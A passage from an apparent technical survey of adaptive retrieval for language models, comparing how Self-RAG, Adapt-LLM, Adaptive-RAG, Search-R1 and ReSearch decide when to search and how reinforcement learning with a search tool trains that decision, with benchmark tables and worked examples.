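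If a model has learned a mistake in training and gives a wrong name a probability of 0.95, the token clears FLARE's threshold and doesn't trigger a search. About 90% of pairs of sampled answers also agree, so comparing samples will probably miss the mistake. A second model may catch it if that model didn't learn the same mistake, and a probe may catch it if it was trained on enough similar questions to detect that the model is unreliable on them.

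Min and colleagues found signs of this when they sorted questions by how often the people and things in them appear in the model's training text. Methods based on the model's own uncertainty did worse on names that appear more than 1,000 times than on moderately common ones. They attribute this to overconfidence, which kept the methods from searching even when the model was writing something false. The methods also failed on names that appear at most ten times. For these names, FLARE and DRAGIN did search, but they scored almost the same as no retrieval.

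QuCo-RAG triggers searches using counts from the training text, such as how often two names appear together. On the rarest names, it scored 10 to 17 points higher than using no retrieval. Counts can show that the training text offers little support for a claim, however confident the model is, but not that a well-supported claim has since become false. For facts that change, a system has to search based on the question's topic, even when the model seems certain of the answer.

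## Training the retrieval decision from labelled examples

A confidence signal needs a threshold, and the best threshold varies across question sets. Researchers can instead label questions "retrieve" or "do not retrieve" and train a model to predict the label. Ordinary question sets lack these labels, so researchers have to produce them, and their method determines what "retrieve" means.

Researchers can label a question such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?" in several ways. A stronger model such as GPT-4 would probably label it "retrieve" because the answer is factual, even if the model being trained can already answer it. If the label comes from the trained model's own closed-book answer, it is "retrieve" only if that answer is wrong. Researchers can also try several strategies and use the simplest one that works as the label, which then depends on the retriever as well as the model.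 For example, if a closed-book answer and a single retrieval both fail but repeated searching succeeds, the label is "search repeatedly".

### Self-RAG: labels from a stronger model

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) relied on GPT-4's judgement to label examples. It added special tokens, called reflection tokens, to Llama 2's vocabulary. The model writes these alongside its answer, normally one sentence at a time.

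| Token | Values | What it assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | yes, no, continue | Whether retrieved text would help with what comes next |
| IsRel | relevant, irrelevant | Whether a passage is useful for the request |
| IsSup | fully, partially, no support | Whether the passage supports the sentence |
| IsUse | 5 to 1 | Whether the response is helpful, true or not |

"Continue" means that the model should go on using a passage it already has. Training takes four steps:

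1. The researchers prompt GPT-4 for roughly 4,000 to 20,000 labels of each kind. For Retrieve, GPT-4 judges whether finding documents on the web would help to produce a better response.
2. They fine-tune a copy of Llama 2 7B, called the critic, to reproduce GPT-4's labels.
3. The critic goes through about 150,000 requests with known responses. Where it predicts that retrieval would help, the program inserts a passage before the sentence, and the critic adds the other tokens. All this happens offline, before the final model's training begins.
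4. The researchers train the final model on the annotated texts by ordinary next-token prediction.

If $x$ is the request, $y$ the response and $r$ the reflection tokens, the last step adjusts the model $M$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\log p_M(y,r\mid x)$$

The loss excludes the inserted passages, so the model learns to write answers and reflection tokens but not the passages themselves. It does not need the critic after training.

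About 92,000 of Self-RAG's training examples are general instructions, and 54,000 come from datasets that require factual knowledge. The data therefore includes many complete texts that need no search. Toolformer's filter removed texts of this kind from its training data.

The researchers compared 20 of GPT-4's labels of each kind with their own judgement and agreed with 95% of the Retrieve labels. The critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of Retrieve labels, but only 73.5% of usefulness scores. Neither check compares the Retrieve labels with what Llama 2 can answer without retrieval. Two factual questions can get the same label even if Llama 2 knows the answer to only one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that uses Self-RAG as an example, describes adaptive methods as ones where the model retrieves "only when it recognizes a knowledge gap", but Self-RAG's labels contain no direct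 information about such gaps.

### Choosing among passages

When the finished model answers a request, the program can let it write the Retrieve token itself or apply a threshold $\delta$. With a threshold, it searches if

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes})+p(\text{no})}>\delta$$

The program searches with the request and the previous sentence rather than a query written by the model. During data preparation, it searched with the request and the whole known response, so the passages in training were probably more relevant than those the model gets in use.

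The program then gives the model each passage separately, and the model writes one candidate sentence per passage. For passage $d$ and candidate $y_t$, the score is

$$f(y_t,d)=p(y_t\mid x,d,y_{<t})+1.0\,s_{\text{rel}}+1.0\,s_{\text{sup}}+0.5\,s_{\text{use}}$$

Here $s_{\text{rel}}$ is the probability of "relevant", and $s_{\text{sup}}$ is the probability of "fully supported" plus half that of "partially supported". To get $s_{\text{use}}$, the program converts the values 1 to 5 to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, then averages them, weighted by the model's probabilities. The probabilities for each kind of token add up to 1.

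Suppose a user asks which university Joe Biden attended, and the retriever returns two passages. Passage A describes his honorary professorship at the University of Pennsylvania, and the model's candidate says that he attended Pennsylvania. Passage B describes his degree from the University of Delaware, and the candidate says that he attended Delaware. The numbers are invented:

| | Passage A | Passage B |
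|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Relevant | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Fully / partially / not supported | 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 |
| $s_{\text{sup}}$ | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| $s_{\text{use}}$ | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **Total score** | **1.925** | **2.50** |

For passage A the sum is $0.50+0.85+0.25+0.5\times0.65=1.925$. Passage B scores higher because it supports its sentence. Without the support score, A would total 1.675 and B 1.625, and the answer would name the wrong university. The support score is an improvement on FLARE, which puts a rewritten sentence into the answer without checking it, though the same model writes the sentence and assesses it.

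For longer answers, the program keeps the two best candidates at each step and continues from both. A developer can change the weights without retraining the model. Giving more weight to support made Self-RAG's citations more accurate but its text less fluent.

### Results against always retrieving

Asai and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used the 1,399 PopQA questions whose subjects have fewer than 100 monthly page views. In PubHealth, models judge whether claims about public health are true, and in ARC-Challenge they answer multiple-choice science questions. The score for biographies measures factual accuracy. Alpaca is a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

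| | PopQA | TriviaQA | ASQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B, always retrieving | 46.7 | 64.1 | 30.9 | 76.6 | 40.2 | 48.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, same training data, always retrieving | 48.7 | 57.3 | 31.0 | 78.2 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 30.0 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Alpaca 13B, always retrieving | 46.1 | 66.9 | 34.8 | 77.7 | 51.1 | 57.6 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 31.7 | 80.2 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
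| ChatGPT, no retrieval | 29.3 | 74.3 | 35.3 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 75.3 |
| ChatGPT, always retrieving | 50.8 | 65.7 | 40.7 | – | 54.7 | 75.3 |

Self-RAG 7B beat a Llama 2 baseline trained on the same requests and responses by 6 to 9 points on PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth. Its lead was smaller on ARC-Challenge and biographies. On ASQA it scored a point lower, but 66.9% of its citations supported the text, compared with 5.0% for the baseline. The baseline had seen no passages in training, so Self-RAG's gains may come from practice in using passages rather than from its retrieval decisions.

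Always retrieving lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 74.3 to 65.7 on TriviaQA and from 70.1 to 54.7 on PubHealth. On both, retrieval made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, which illustrates why a model might need to decide case by case whether to search. But Self-RAG's results don't show that it solved this problem by retrieving less, because Asai and colleagues set the threshold to 0.2 for most tasks to encourage retrieval. At 0.2, the program searches even when "no" is almost four times as likely as "yes". For ASQA, where answers need citations, they set it to 0, so the program always searches.

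Self-RAG also depended heavily on the passages it retrieved. On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2% of the 7B model's correct answers were missing from the passages, compared with 15–20% for the other models Asai and colleagues checked.

### What the Retrieve token contributes

Asai and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using a 7B model trained on 50,000 examples. They tested on only 150 ASQA questions, so small differences in the ASQA scores mean little.

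| | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG with threshold | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| Trained with one passage every time, no reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Always using only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| No support score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |
| Searching only when the model writes "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Never retrieving | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |

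Retrieval with the threshold raised the score on PopQA by 20.8 points, but retrieval raised it by only 3.6 when the model's own Retrieve token made the decision. PopQA's questions are about obscure subjects, where a model should search, so the model was searching far too little. On PubHealth, retrieval made almost no difference, so Self-RAG's high score there must come mostly from its training.

Choosing among several passages helped Self-RAG on PopQA, where using only the top passage lowered its score by 3.7 points. The evidence for its ranking of passages is therefore stronger than the evidence for its decisions about when to search.

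Raising the threshold made the model search much less often. Accuracy fell more on PopQA than on PubHealth, as the two ablation results would suggest. Zhang, Fang and Chen (2024), in *RetrievalQA*, tested Self-RAG 7B on 1,271 questions about recent events, obscure subjects and invented personal diaries. They kept only questions on which GPT-4's closed-book answer shared no words with the correct one, so nearly all should need a search.

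| Threshold | Questions searched | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.0% | 31.9 |
| 0.5 | 23.0% | 10.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.0% | 6.0 |
| None (the model's own token decides) | 0.4% | 6.0 |

The last row agrees with the PopQA ablation: left to its own token, Self-RAG hardly searched.

When Zhang and colleagues asked an ordinary Llama 2 7B whether it needed to retrieve, it answered yes for 80.3% of the same questions. A model that always answered yes would score 100% on this test, so the high rate doesn't necessarily show good judgement. A few labelled examples in the prompt can also change the decision. Without examples, GPT-3.5 requested a search on 49.3% of the questions. When the prompt included today's date, two obscure questions labelled "yes" and two easy ones labelled "no", it requested a search on 86.3%, and its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 35.8%.

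### Adapt-LLM: labels from the model's own mistakes

Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, based each label on whether the model being trained could already answer the question. Their method, Adapt-LLM, first has Llama 2 7B answer every question in a training set closed-book. If the answer matches the reference, the question and the reference answer become a training example. If it doesn't, the program creates two examples. The first trains the model to respond to the question with a special retrieval token, and the second trains it to answer the question when given a passage known to contain the answer.

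Moskvoretskii and colleagues use the same label to measure self-knowledge. It shows only that the model failed, not that a search would have helped, and a correct answer can count as a failure if it is worded differently. Llama 2 failed on 74.7% of Natural Questions and 87.5% of SQuAD.

Labruna and colleagues trained a version on each set, along with one model that never retrieves and one that always does. They tested all of them on PopQA, with one Contriever passage per search:

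| Training set | Never retrieving | Always retrieving | Adapt-LLM | Adapt-LLM's search rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 21.4 | 35.9 | 36.8 | 82.3% |
| SQuAD | 21.2 | 36.6 | 38.2 | 83.9% |

The version trained on SQuAD skipped the search on 16% of questions and got 62.9% of those right, compared with 57.7% for the model that always retrieves. Skipping those searches accounts for about 0.8 points ($0.161\times5.2$) of the 1.6-point lead. The rest must come from better answers on the questions where both models retrieved, perhaps because their training examples differed.

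Adapt-LLM learned something useful about when to search, but it avoided only about one search in six. It also searched more often for less popular subjects, even though it was never given page views. On a quarter of PopQA, the version trained on SQuAD scored 37.3 and the version trained on Natural Questions scored 35.3, compared with 36.8 for a method that used a popularity threshold to decide when to search. The threshold method searched on 99.9% of the questions, so it was effectively always searching.

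Better decisions about when to search could not have fixed most of the remaining errors. When Adapt-LLM searched, it still got two-thirds of the answers wrong. On SQuAD's development questions, it answered 89.4% correctly when given the dataset's own passage but only 22.5% when given the top passage retrieved by Contriever. The training data always paired a "retrieve" label with a good passage, but actual searches often returned bad ones.

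### Adaptive-RAG: labels from the simplest strategy that works

*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) tests three strategies on each training question: answering closed-book, retrieving once, and searching repeatedly while reasoning. It labels the question with the simplest strategy that produces a correct answer. If all three fail, it labels questions from single-hop datasets "retrieve once" and those from multi-hop datasets "search repeatedly".

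A separate classifier with 770 million parameters learns to predict the label from the question alone. The answering model needs no training. Jeong and colleagues used 500 test questions from each of six datasets, three single-hop and three multi-hop, with BM25 as the retriever. The table gives the percentage of outputs containing the correct answer, with the average number of retrieval steps in brackets. The FLAN-T5 models have 3 and 11 billion parameters.

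| | FLAN-T5-XL | FLAN-T5-XXL | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieving | 16.0 (0) | 19.3 (0) | 44.3 (0) |
| Retrieving once | 38.9 (1) | 41.9 (1) | 45.3 (1) |
| Adaptive-RAG | 42.1 (2.17) | 43.8 (1.35) | 49.0 (1.03) |
| Always searching repeatedly | 43.7 (4.69) | 45.2 (2.13) | 49.7 (2.81) |
| Perfect classifier | 49.9 (1.28) | 52.2 (0.84) | 58.6 (0.50) |

Adaptive-RAG came within two points of the accuracy of searching repeatedly for every question, and took roughly 35–65% fewer steps. With GPT-3.5, it was 3.7 points more accurate than retrieving once, with almost the same number of steps. The perfect classifier did better still, but part of its lead is luck because it picks whichever strategy happened to give a right answer.

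Most of Adaptive-RAG's benefit seems to come from recognizing multi-hop questions. With FLAN-T5-XL, it beat always retrieving once by 10.8 points on MuSiQue, 8.0 on HotpotQA and 3.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA. On Natural Questions it averaged exactly one retrieval and scored the same as that baseline. It scored one point lower on SQuAD and two points lower on TriviaQA.

The classifier was much worse at recognizing what the model already knew. It chose closed-book answers for only 8.6% of questions, a single retrieval for 53.3% and repeated searching for 38.1%. Of the questions that needed no retrieval, it sent 47% to a single retrieval and 22% to repeated searching. Its overall accuracy was 54.5%, and a classifier with only 60 million parameters reached 53.5%, so classifier size wasn't the main limit. A question's wording often shows whether it has several parts, but is a much weaker guide to what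 a particular model has learned.

The labels probably add to the problem. FLAN-T5-XL answered only half of the test questions correctly, even when the best of the three strategies was chosen for each one. If the training questions were similar, all three strategies failed on about half of the questions they were tried on, and those questions were labelled by the type of question set they came from. Jeong and colleagues also added other questions labelled only in this way. When they used only labels from successful attempts, the classifier's accuracy rose to 60.3%, but the final answers got worse, perhaps because the classifier had no examples of the hardest questions.

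### Labels go out of date

Closed-book labels record what one model could answer at one time. Without retrieval, FLAN-T5-XL answered 16.0% of Jeong and colleagues' test questions correctly, and GPT-3.5 answered 44.3%. Switching from FLAN-T5-XL to GPT-3.5 would therefore change the correct label to "do not retrieve" for at least 28% of the questions. Fine-tuning can also change what a model can answer, so Adapt-LLM's labels may already be slightly out of date when training ends.

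Labels based on successful retrieval also depend on the collection being searched. When Dong and colleagues replaced a small pool of passages with a large Wikipedia index, the rescue rate fell by more than half. Many questions that qualified for a "retrieve once" label with the pool would therefore not qualify with the index. Adapt-LLM's labels would stay the same, but only because they don't depend on the retriever.

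Changing facts are harder to handle. If the head of a company resigns after researchers collect the labels, a question about who runs the company keeps the label "do not retrieve" if the model had answered it correctly, and Adapt-LLM's data also gives the old name as the correct answer. Training on this example makes the model more likely to answer from memory when it should search. GPT-4's labels can avoid this problem if GPT-4 identifies the answer as one that may change, which is an advantage of judging the question instead of testing one model's knowledge.

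Developers can relabel the questions for each new model, but this takes more computation each time. Adapt-LLM needs one closed-book answer per question, which means 87,599 answers for SQuAD. Adaptive-RAG needs fewer questions but runs three strategies on each. At the speeds Jeong and colleagues report, running all three on 2,400 questions one after another would take about 20 hours, mostly because repeated searching takes 27 seconds per question. Asking GPT-4 for new labels would not help Self-RAG much, because those labels don't depend on what the new model knows.

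Islam, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Open-RAG*, avoid part of the problem by not relying on the trained token alone. Their model learns Self-RAG's reflection tokens, but to decide whether to search, the program makes the model draft an answer without retrieval and measures its confidence. The measure is either the lowest token probability or the geometric mean of the $m$ token probabilities:

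$$f_{\min}=\min_i p_i\qquad f_{\text{mean}}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m}p_i\Big)^{1/m}$$

A program can decide whether to search from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in its answer. It takes either the lowest probability or the geometric mean, and searches if the result is below a threshold. For an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the lowest is 0.4 and the geometric mean is 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers a search only if the program uses the lowest. This signal changes with the model, but it requires a threshold and doesn't trigger a search when the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

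In 2025, Luo, Gema and colleagues tested self-training, a supervised method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct attempts with and without tools, so the labels come from the model being trained. Repeating this in rounds, as TALM did, would keep the labels closer to what the model currently knows. In *MBA-RAG*, Tang, Gao and colleagues argue that classifiers with a single label per question are too rigid, and they use reinforcement learning to choose the strategy instead. In SAAS, a later search agent, the boundary between what the model knows and what it needs to look up is redrawn during reinforcement learning.

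## Reinforcement learning with a live search tool

In *WebGPT*, an early attempt to teach a model to search by reinforcement learning, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-only web browser, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 human judgements of which of two answers was better, and trained a reward model to predict those judgements. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's scores for the searching model's answers. People preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitating model 58% of the time. When the imitating model instead wrote 64 answers and only the highest-scoring one was kept, people preferred that answer 68% of the time, so the best version of WebGPT used no reinforcement learning.

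### Why final answers are enough

By 2025, researchers could train a model to search without demonstrations or human judgements. They needed only questions with known answers, and public question sets contain many thousands of those.

Ordinary fine-tuning can't teach a model to search from a dataset of only questions and answers, because the dataset has no example searches to learn from. Training also can't backpropagate from the answer through the search engine to improve the query, because the engine returns text, not a gradient that shows how a slightly different query would have changed the result. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems. It needs only a score for the final answer, and it adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, so the search engine's inner workings don't matter.

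TALM used the same principle in 2022, but it needed worked examples to start from. Newer models can follow a written description of a search tool, so some of their first attempts contain usable search calls. Training can then make the successful ones more common. Because the feedback comes from the current model's attempts, it doesn't go out of date as closed-book labels do.

### The Search-R1 loop

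Jin and colleagues based Search-R1 on the training method of DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned to reason at length from rewards for right answers, and added a search engine. Pairs of tags divide each rollout into parts:

| Tags | Contents | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Think | Reasoning | Model |
| Search | A query | Model |
| Information | Retrieved passages | Program |
| Answer | The final answer | Model |

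In the prompt, Jin and colleagues tell the model to reason whenever it gets new information, to search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and to search as often as it wants. They don't require a search or recommend a strategy, because they wanted to see what the model would learn by itself. A rollout goes like this:

1. The model writes until it closes a search tag or an answer tag, or ends its text.
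2. If it has closed a search tag, the program sends the query to the retriever and adds the top three passages to the text.
3. If it has closed an answer tag, the rollout ends.
4. If it has done neither, the program adds the words "My action is not correct. Let me rethink."
5. Each pass through these steps counts as one action. After four actions the program ends the rollout, with or without an answer.

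The published algorithm counts the answer toward its limit on actions, so the model can search at most three times before answering, regardless of how many searches the prompt allows. The search tool is live in that it runs during training and responds to the model's own queries, but it searches a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

The program then scores the rollout by exact match:

$$r=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the final answer matches the reference}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

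This is an outcome-only reward, so the reasoning, queries, passages and number of searches do not affect it. Jin and colleagues avoided a learned reward model like WebGPT's because it would add computation and because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the form of the reward.

### PPO and GRPO

A single score for a whole rollout doesn't show how much credit each token deserves. To assign that credit, reinforcement learning algorithms compute an advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. Training then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) names PPO and GRPO as the main algorithms for training research agents, and Jin and colleagues tried both.

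PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in the rollout. With Search-R1's settings, the advantage of token $t$ is essentially

$$A_t=r-V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the critic's prediction from the text up to that point. If the critic predicts 0.3 and the answer turns out to be right, the advantage is 0.7.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no critic. The model attempts the same question several times, five in Search-R1, and the program compares the attempts with each other. In the version that Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSearch*, use, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

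$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of attempts. Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ gets this same advantage.

Both algorithms limit how far one batch of rollouts can change the model. Let $\rho_t$ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the rollout. The quantity that training maximizes for each token is

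$$\min\big(\rho_tA,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.30. If its advantage is positive, raising the probability beyond 0.36 brings no further gain, and if its advantage is negative, neither does lowering it below 0.24. A small additional penalty keeps the model close to its starting version.

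### One group of four rollouts

Suppose the model attempts the question "Why did the founder of Versus die?" four times during GRPO training. Each attempt can take up to five actions, enough for four searches and an answer.

| What the model does | Searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that Gianni Versace was the founder, looks up his death and answers correctly | 1 | 1 | +1 |
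| Looks up the founder, looks up his death, searches twice more to confirm it and answers correctly | 4 | 1 | +1 |
| Guesses that the founder died of an illness | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Finds only passages about a court case and answers wrongly | 2 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are $(1-0.5)/0.5=+1$ and $(0-0.5)/0.5=-1$.

The rollout with four searches gets the same advantage as the rollout with one, so training makes its two wasted searches more likely along with its two useful ones. *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them* (2025) states explicitly that, in its version of GRPO, the reward and the advantage are constant across all steps of a rollout. In Search-R1, GRPO averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a long rollout has less weight. This slightly weakens the reinforcement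 of a wasted search but can't turn it into a penalty.

The same bluntness affects failed attempts. If one of the two queries in the last rollout was sensible, training still makes it less likely.

PPO can treat wasted searches differently. After the second search in the four-search rollout, the critic may predict a reward of 0.95 because the answer is already in the text. The confirming searches then get an advantage of about 0.05, so PPO with a good critic would barely reinforce them, though it wouldn't penalize them either.

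A model can learn whether to search from outcome-only rewards. If it answers a kind of question correctly more often with a search than without one, rollouts with a search earn higher rewards on average, and searching becomes more common. If the retrieved passages tend to mislead the model, searching becomes less common. But these rewards ignore the resources a search uses, so they favor searching even when it raises accuracy by only a tenth of a point. And if every rollout in a group is correct, all their advantages are zero, so GRPO does nothing to change a model that always makes four searches when one would be enough. Later methods subtract a penalty from the reward for each search.

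### Leaving retrieved passages out of the loss

A Search-R1 rollout contains a lot of text that the model didn't write. If each search adds 400 tokens of Wikipedia passages, and the model writes 200 tokens in a rollout with two searches, then the passages make up 80% of the rollout. If the training rule applied to the whole rollout, it would make these passages more probable after a right answer and less probable after a wrong one. That would teach the model to write or avoid encyclopedia text, which is unrelated to searching well.

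Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens, much as Self-RAG did. Let $I_t$ be 1 if the model wrote token $t$ and 0 if the program inserted it. Training maximizes the average over the model's own tokens only:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_t I_t}\sum_{t:\,I_t=1}\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

The passages still influence what the model writes next, because they remain in its input.

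Masking raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on the seven test sets from 34.3 to 43.1, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 26.2 to 30.3.

### Results

Jin and colleagues trained base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The base models had only learned to predict text, while the instruct models had also learned to follow instructions. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so the other five test sets measure how well the skill carries over. For retrieval, they used E5, which compares embeddings. They trained for 500 steps on eight GPUs, with PPO as the default algorithm.

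These are the exact-match scores at 7 billion parameters:

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 13.4 | 40.8 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 25.0 | 3.1 | 12.0 | 18.1 |
| Prompted to search, untrained (Search-o1) | 15.1 | 44.3 | 13.1 | 18.7 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 29.6 | 20.6 |
| One retrieval, untrained | 34.9 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 23.5 | 5.8 | 20.8 | 30.4 |
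| Reinforcement learning without search | 29.7 | 53.9 | 20.2 | 24.2 | 27.3 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1, instruct | 39.3 | 61.0 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 36.8 | 38.5 |
| Search-R1, base | 48.0 | 63.8 | 45.7 | 43.3 | 38.2 | 19.6 | 43.2 | 43.1 |

An untrained model that decided for itself when to search scored 20.6, well below the 30.4 of a model that always retrieved once. Training reversed the result, with Search-R1 beating single retrieval by 5 to 7 points on TriviaQA and PopQA and by 13 to 22 points on the four multi-hop sets. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so its score has a standard error of more than four points, but overall the gains are clearly largest on questions that need a second query.

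However, some of Search-R1's 12.7-point lead over the untrained model with one retrieval comes from better answering rather than better searching. Reinforcement learning without search raised the average score from 18.1 to 27.6, and the Natural Questions score from 13.4 to 29.7. The model can't have learned many new facts from being told which of its answers were right, so it probably learned to recall facts better and to phrase answers in the short form that exact match requires. Search-R1 had the same practice, unlike the untrained model. A fairer baseline, which the comparison doesn't include, would be a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer from one fixed retrieval.

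The smaller 3-billion-parameter base model gained much less, averaging 30.3 against 27.0 for retrieving once. It barely improved on retrieving once on MuSiQue (4.9 against 4.7) and Bamboogle (8.8 against 8.0), so it seems not to have learned to combine several searches. The instruct version did somewhat better, averaging 32.5. The 14-billion-parameter base model reached 47.9, against 28.1 for retrieving once.

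A small change to the reward was enough to teach a small model this skill. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) added a reward for using the tags correctly. The 3-billion-parameter base model's average score rose from 30.3 to 38.9, with MuSiQue rising from 4.9 to 15.0 and Bamboogle from 8.8 to 32.3.

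The choice between PPO and GRPO also usually made little difference. GRPO averaged about one point higher on three of the four models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, but on the 7-billion-parameter base model it averaged only 35.0, compared with 43.1 for PPO. GRPO learned faster at first, because PPO's critic needs training before its predictions are useful. But GRPO's rewards sometimes collapsed after many steps, and Jin and colleagues then went back to the last stable version of the model.

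The 7-billion-parameter base model did worse with larger groups, averaging 41.0 with one rollout per question, 36.3 with three and 35.0 with five. With one rollout there is nothing to compare, so GRPO becomes REINFORCE, an older algorithm in which the advantage is the reward itself. Wrong attempts then contribute nothing to training, much as in TALM. So on this model, learning only from successes worked better than also learning from failures, although one training run per setting is weak evidence for a general rule.

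### More searches as training goes on

The number of searches per question rose during Search-R1's training. In the first 100 steps, the base model's responses became much shorter as it dropped filler words, and its reward rose slightly. After that, it began to search often, and both its response length and its reward rose sharply.

Part of this increase is desirable, since many of the training questions need two searches. But an outcome-only reward also permits unnecessary searches, and Jin and colleagues give an example. The task is to name the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. Trained without search, the model guesses Beyoncé and Houston. Search-R1 looks up the perfume and finds Britney Spears, then looks up her birthplace and finds McComb, Mississippi. It already has the full answer, but it searches a third time, for the location of McComb.

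Jin and colleagues describe the third search as self-verification, but it could only repeat what the model had just read. A reward for right answers will encourage checking where it catches mistakes. Luo's measurements of over-search suggest that redundant searches like this one are common in the trained model.

### ReSearch

*ReSearch* uses nearly the same loop and also masks retrieved text, but it trains only on MuSiQue, using 19,938 multi-hop questions. Each search returns five passages instead of three. Chen and colleagues trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters using GRPO, with five rollouts per question.

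The reward is also less strict than exact match. A rollout's reward is the F1 score of its answer, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit. A rollout that scores zero still gets 0.1 if it follows the required format.

A format reward of 0.1 can strongly affect training because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and two of them follow the format. The rewards 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0 give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right. If one rollout then gets the answer right, the rewards might be 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the advantages +1.72, −0.49, −0.49 and −0.74. The format reward therefore has a strong effect while every answer is wrong and a weak one once some are right, which sensibly favors learning the format before learning to answer correctly.

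| Exact match | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval, untrained (7 billion) | 31.9 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 20.8 |
| ReSearch, base (7 billion) | 40.6 | 44.7 | 21.7 | 43.2 |
| ReSearch, instruct (7 billion) | 43.5 | 47.6 | 22.3 | 42.4 |
| ReSearch, instruct (32 billion) | 46.7 | 44.9 | 26.4 | 56.8 |

These scores are close to Search-R1's, except on 2WikiMultihopQA, where ReSearch is well ahead. The two used different training questions, passages and rewards, so it is impossible to say why. Exact match understates how often the answers were right. When GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers meant the same as the references, the 7-billion-parameter instruct model scored 63.6 on HotpotQA, compared with 43.5 under exact match.

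The number of searches grew throughout training here too. The 32-billion-parameter models at first wrote long answers from memory and only later turned to searching. But Chen and colleagues trained and tested only on multi-hop questions, so their results can't show whether the models would skip unnecessary searches.

The method can teach a model to recover from a bad search, which Toolformer could not learn to do. In one rollout, the question is who won the 2018 presidential election in the country where Martín Ramírez Pech's party operates. The first search returns results about a different Martín Ramírez. The model notes the mistake and adds "political party" to the query. It then concludes that Ramírez Pech belongs to Mexico's Labor Party, looks up the Mexican election and answers correctly.

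In the shortened form that Chen and colleagues print, the second set of results doesn't mention him. It contains passages about the Labor Party and two other Mexican politicians. The model may have guessed the party, but the country was right, so the final answer was too. An outcome-only reward treats such a lucky guess the same as a well-supported step.

### What changes when the reward, model or search engine changes

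The follow-up study by Jin and colleagues tested the format reward on 12 combinations of model and algorithm. The reward raised the average score in eight and lowered it in four. Base models benefited most, because they haven't learned to follow instructions and often get the tags wrong, which prevents the search from running. An extra reward for retrieving a passage that contains the answer brought no consistent gain.

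A model already trained to reason can be a worse starting point than an ordinary base model. Jin and colleagues tried a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. With PPO, it averaged 34.4, against 43.4 for the base model. With GRPO, its training collapsed and it averaged 10.0. The reasoning model followed the format poorly and rarely searched early in training. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behavior that a model already shows sometimes, so a model that almost never searches has almost no successful searches to learn from.

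The most direct evidence that outcome-only rewards can teach a model whether to search comes from changing the search engine. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with four retrievers and tested each version with the retriever it had trained on:

| Retriever in training | Average score | How searching changed |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 24.1 | The model soon stopped searching |
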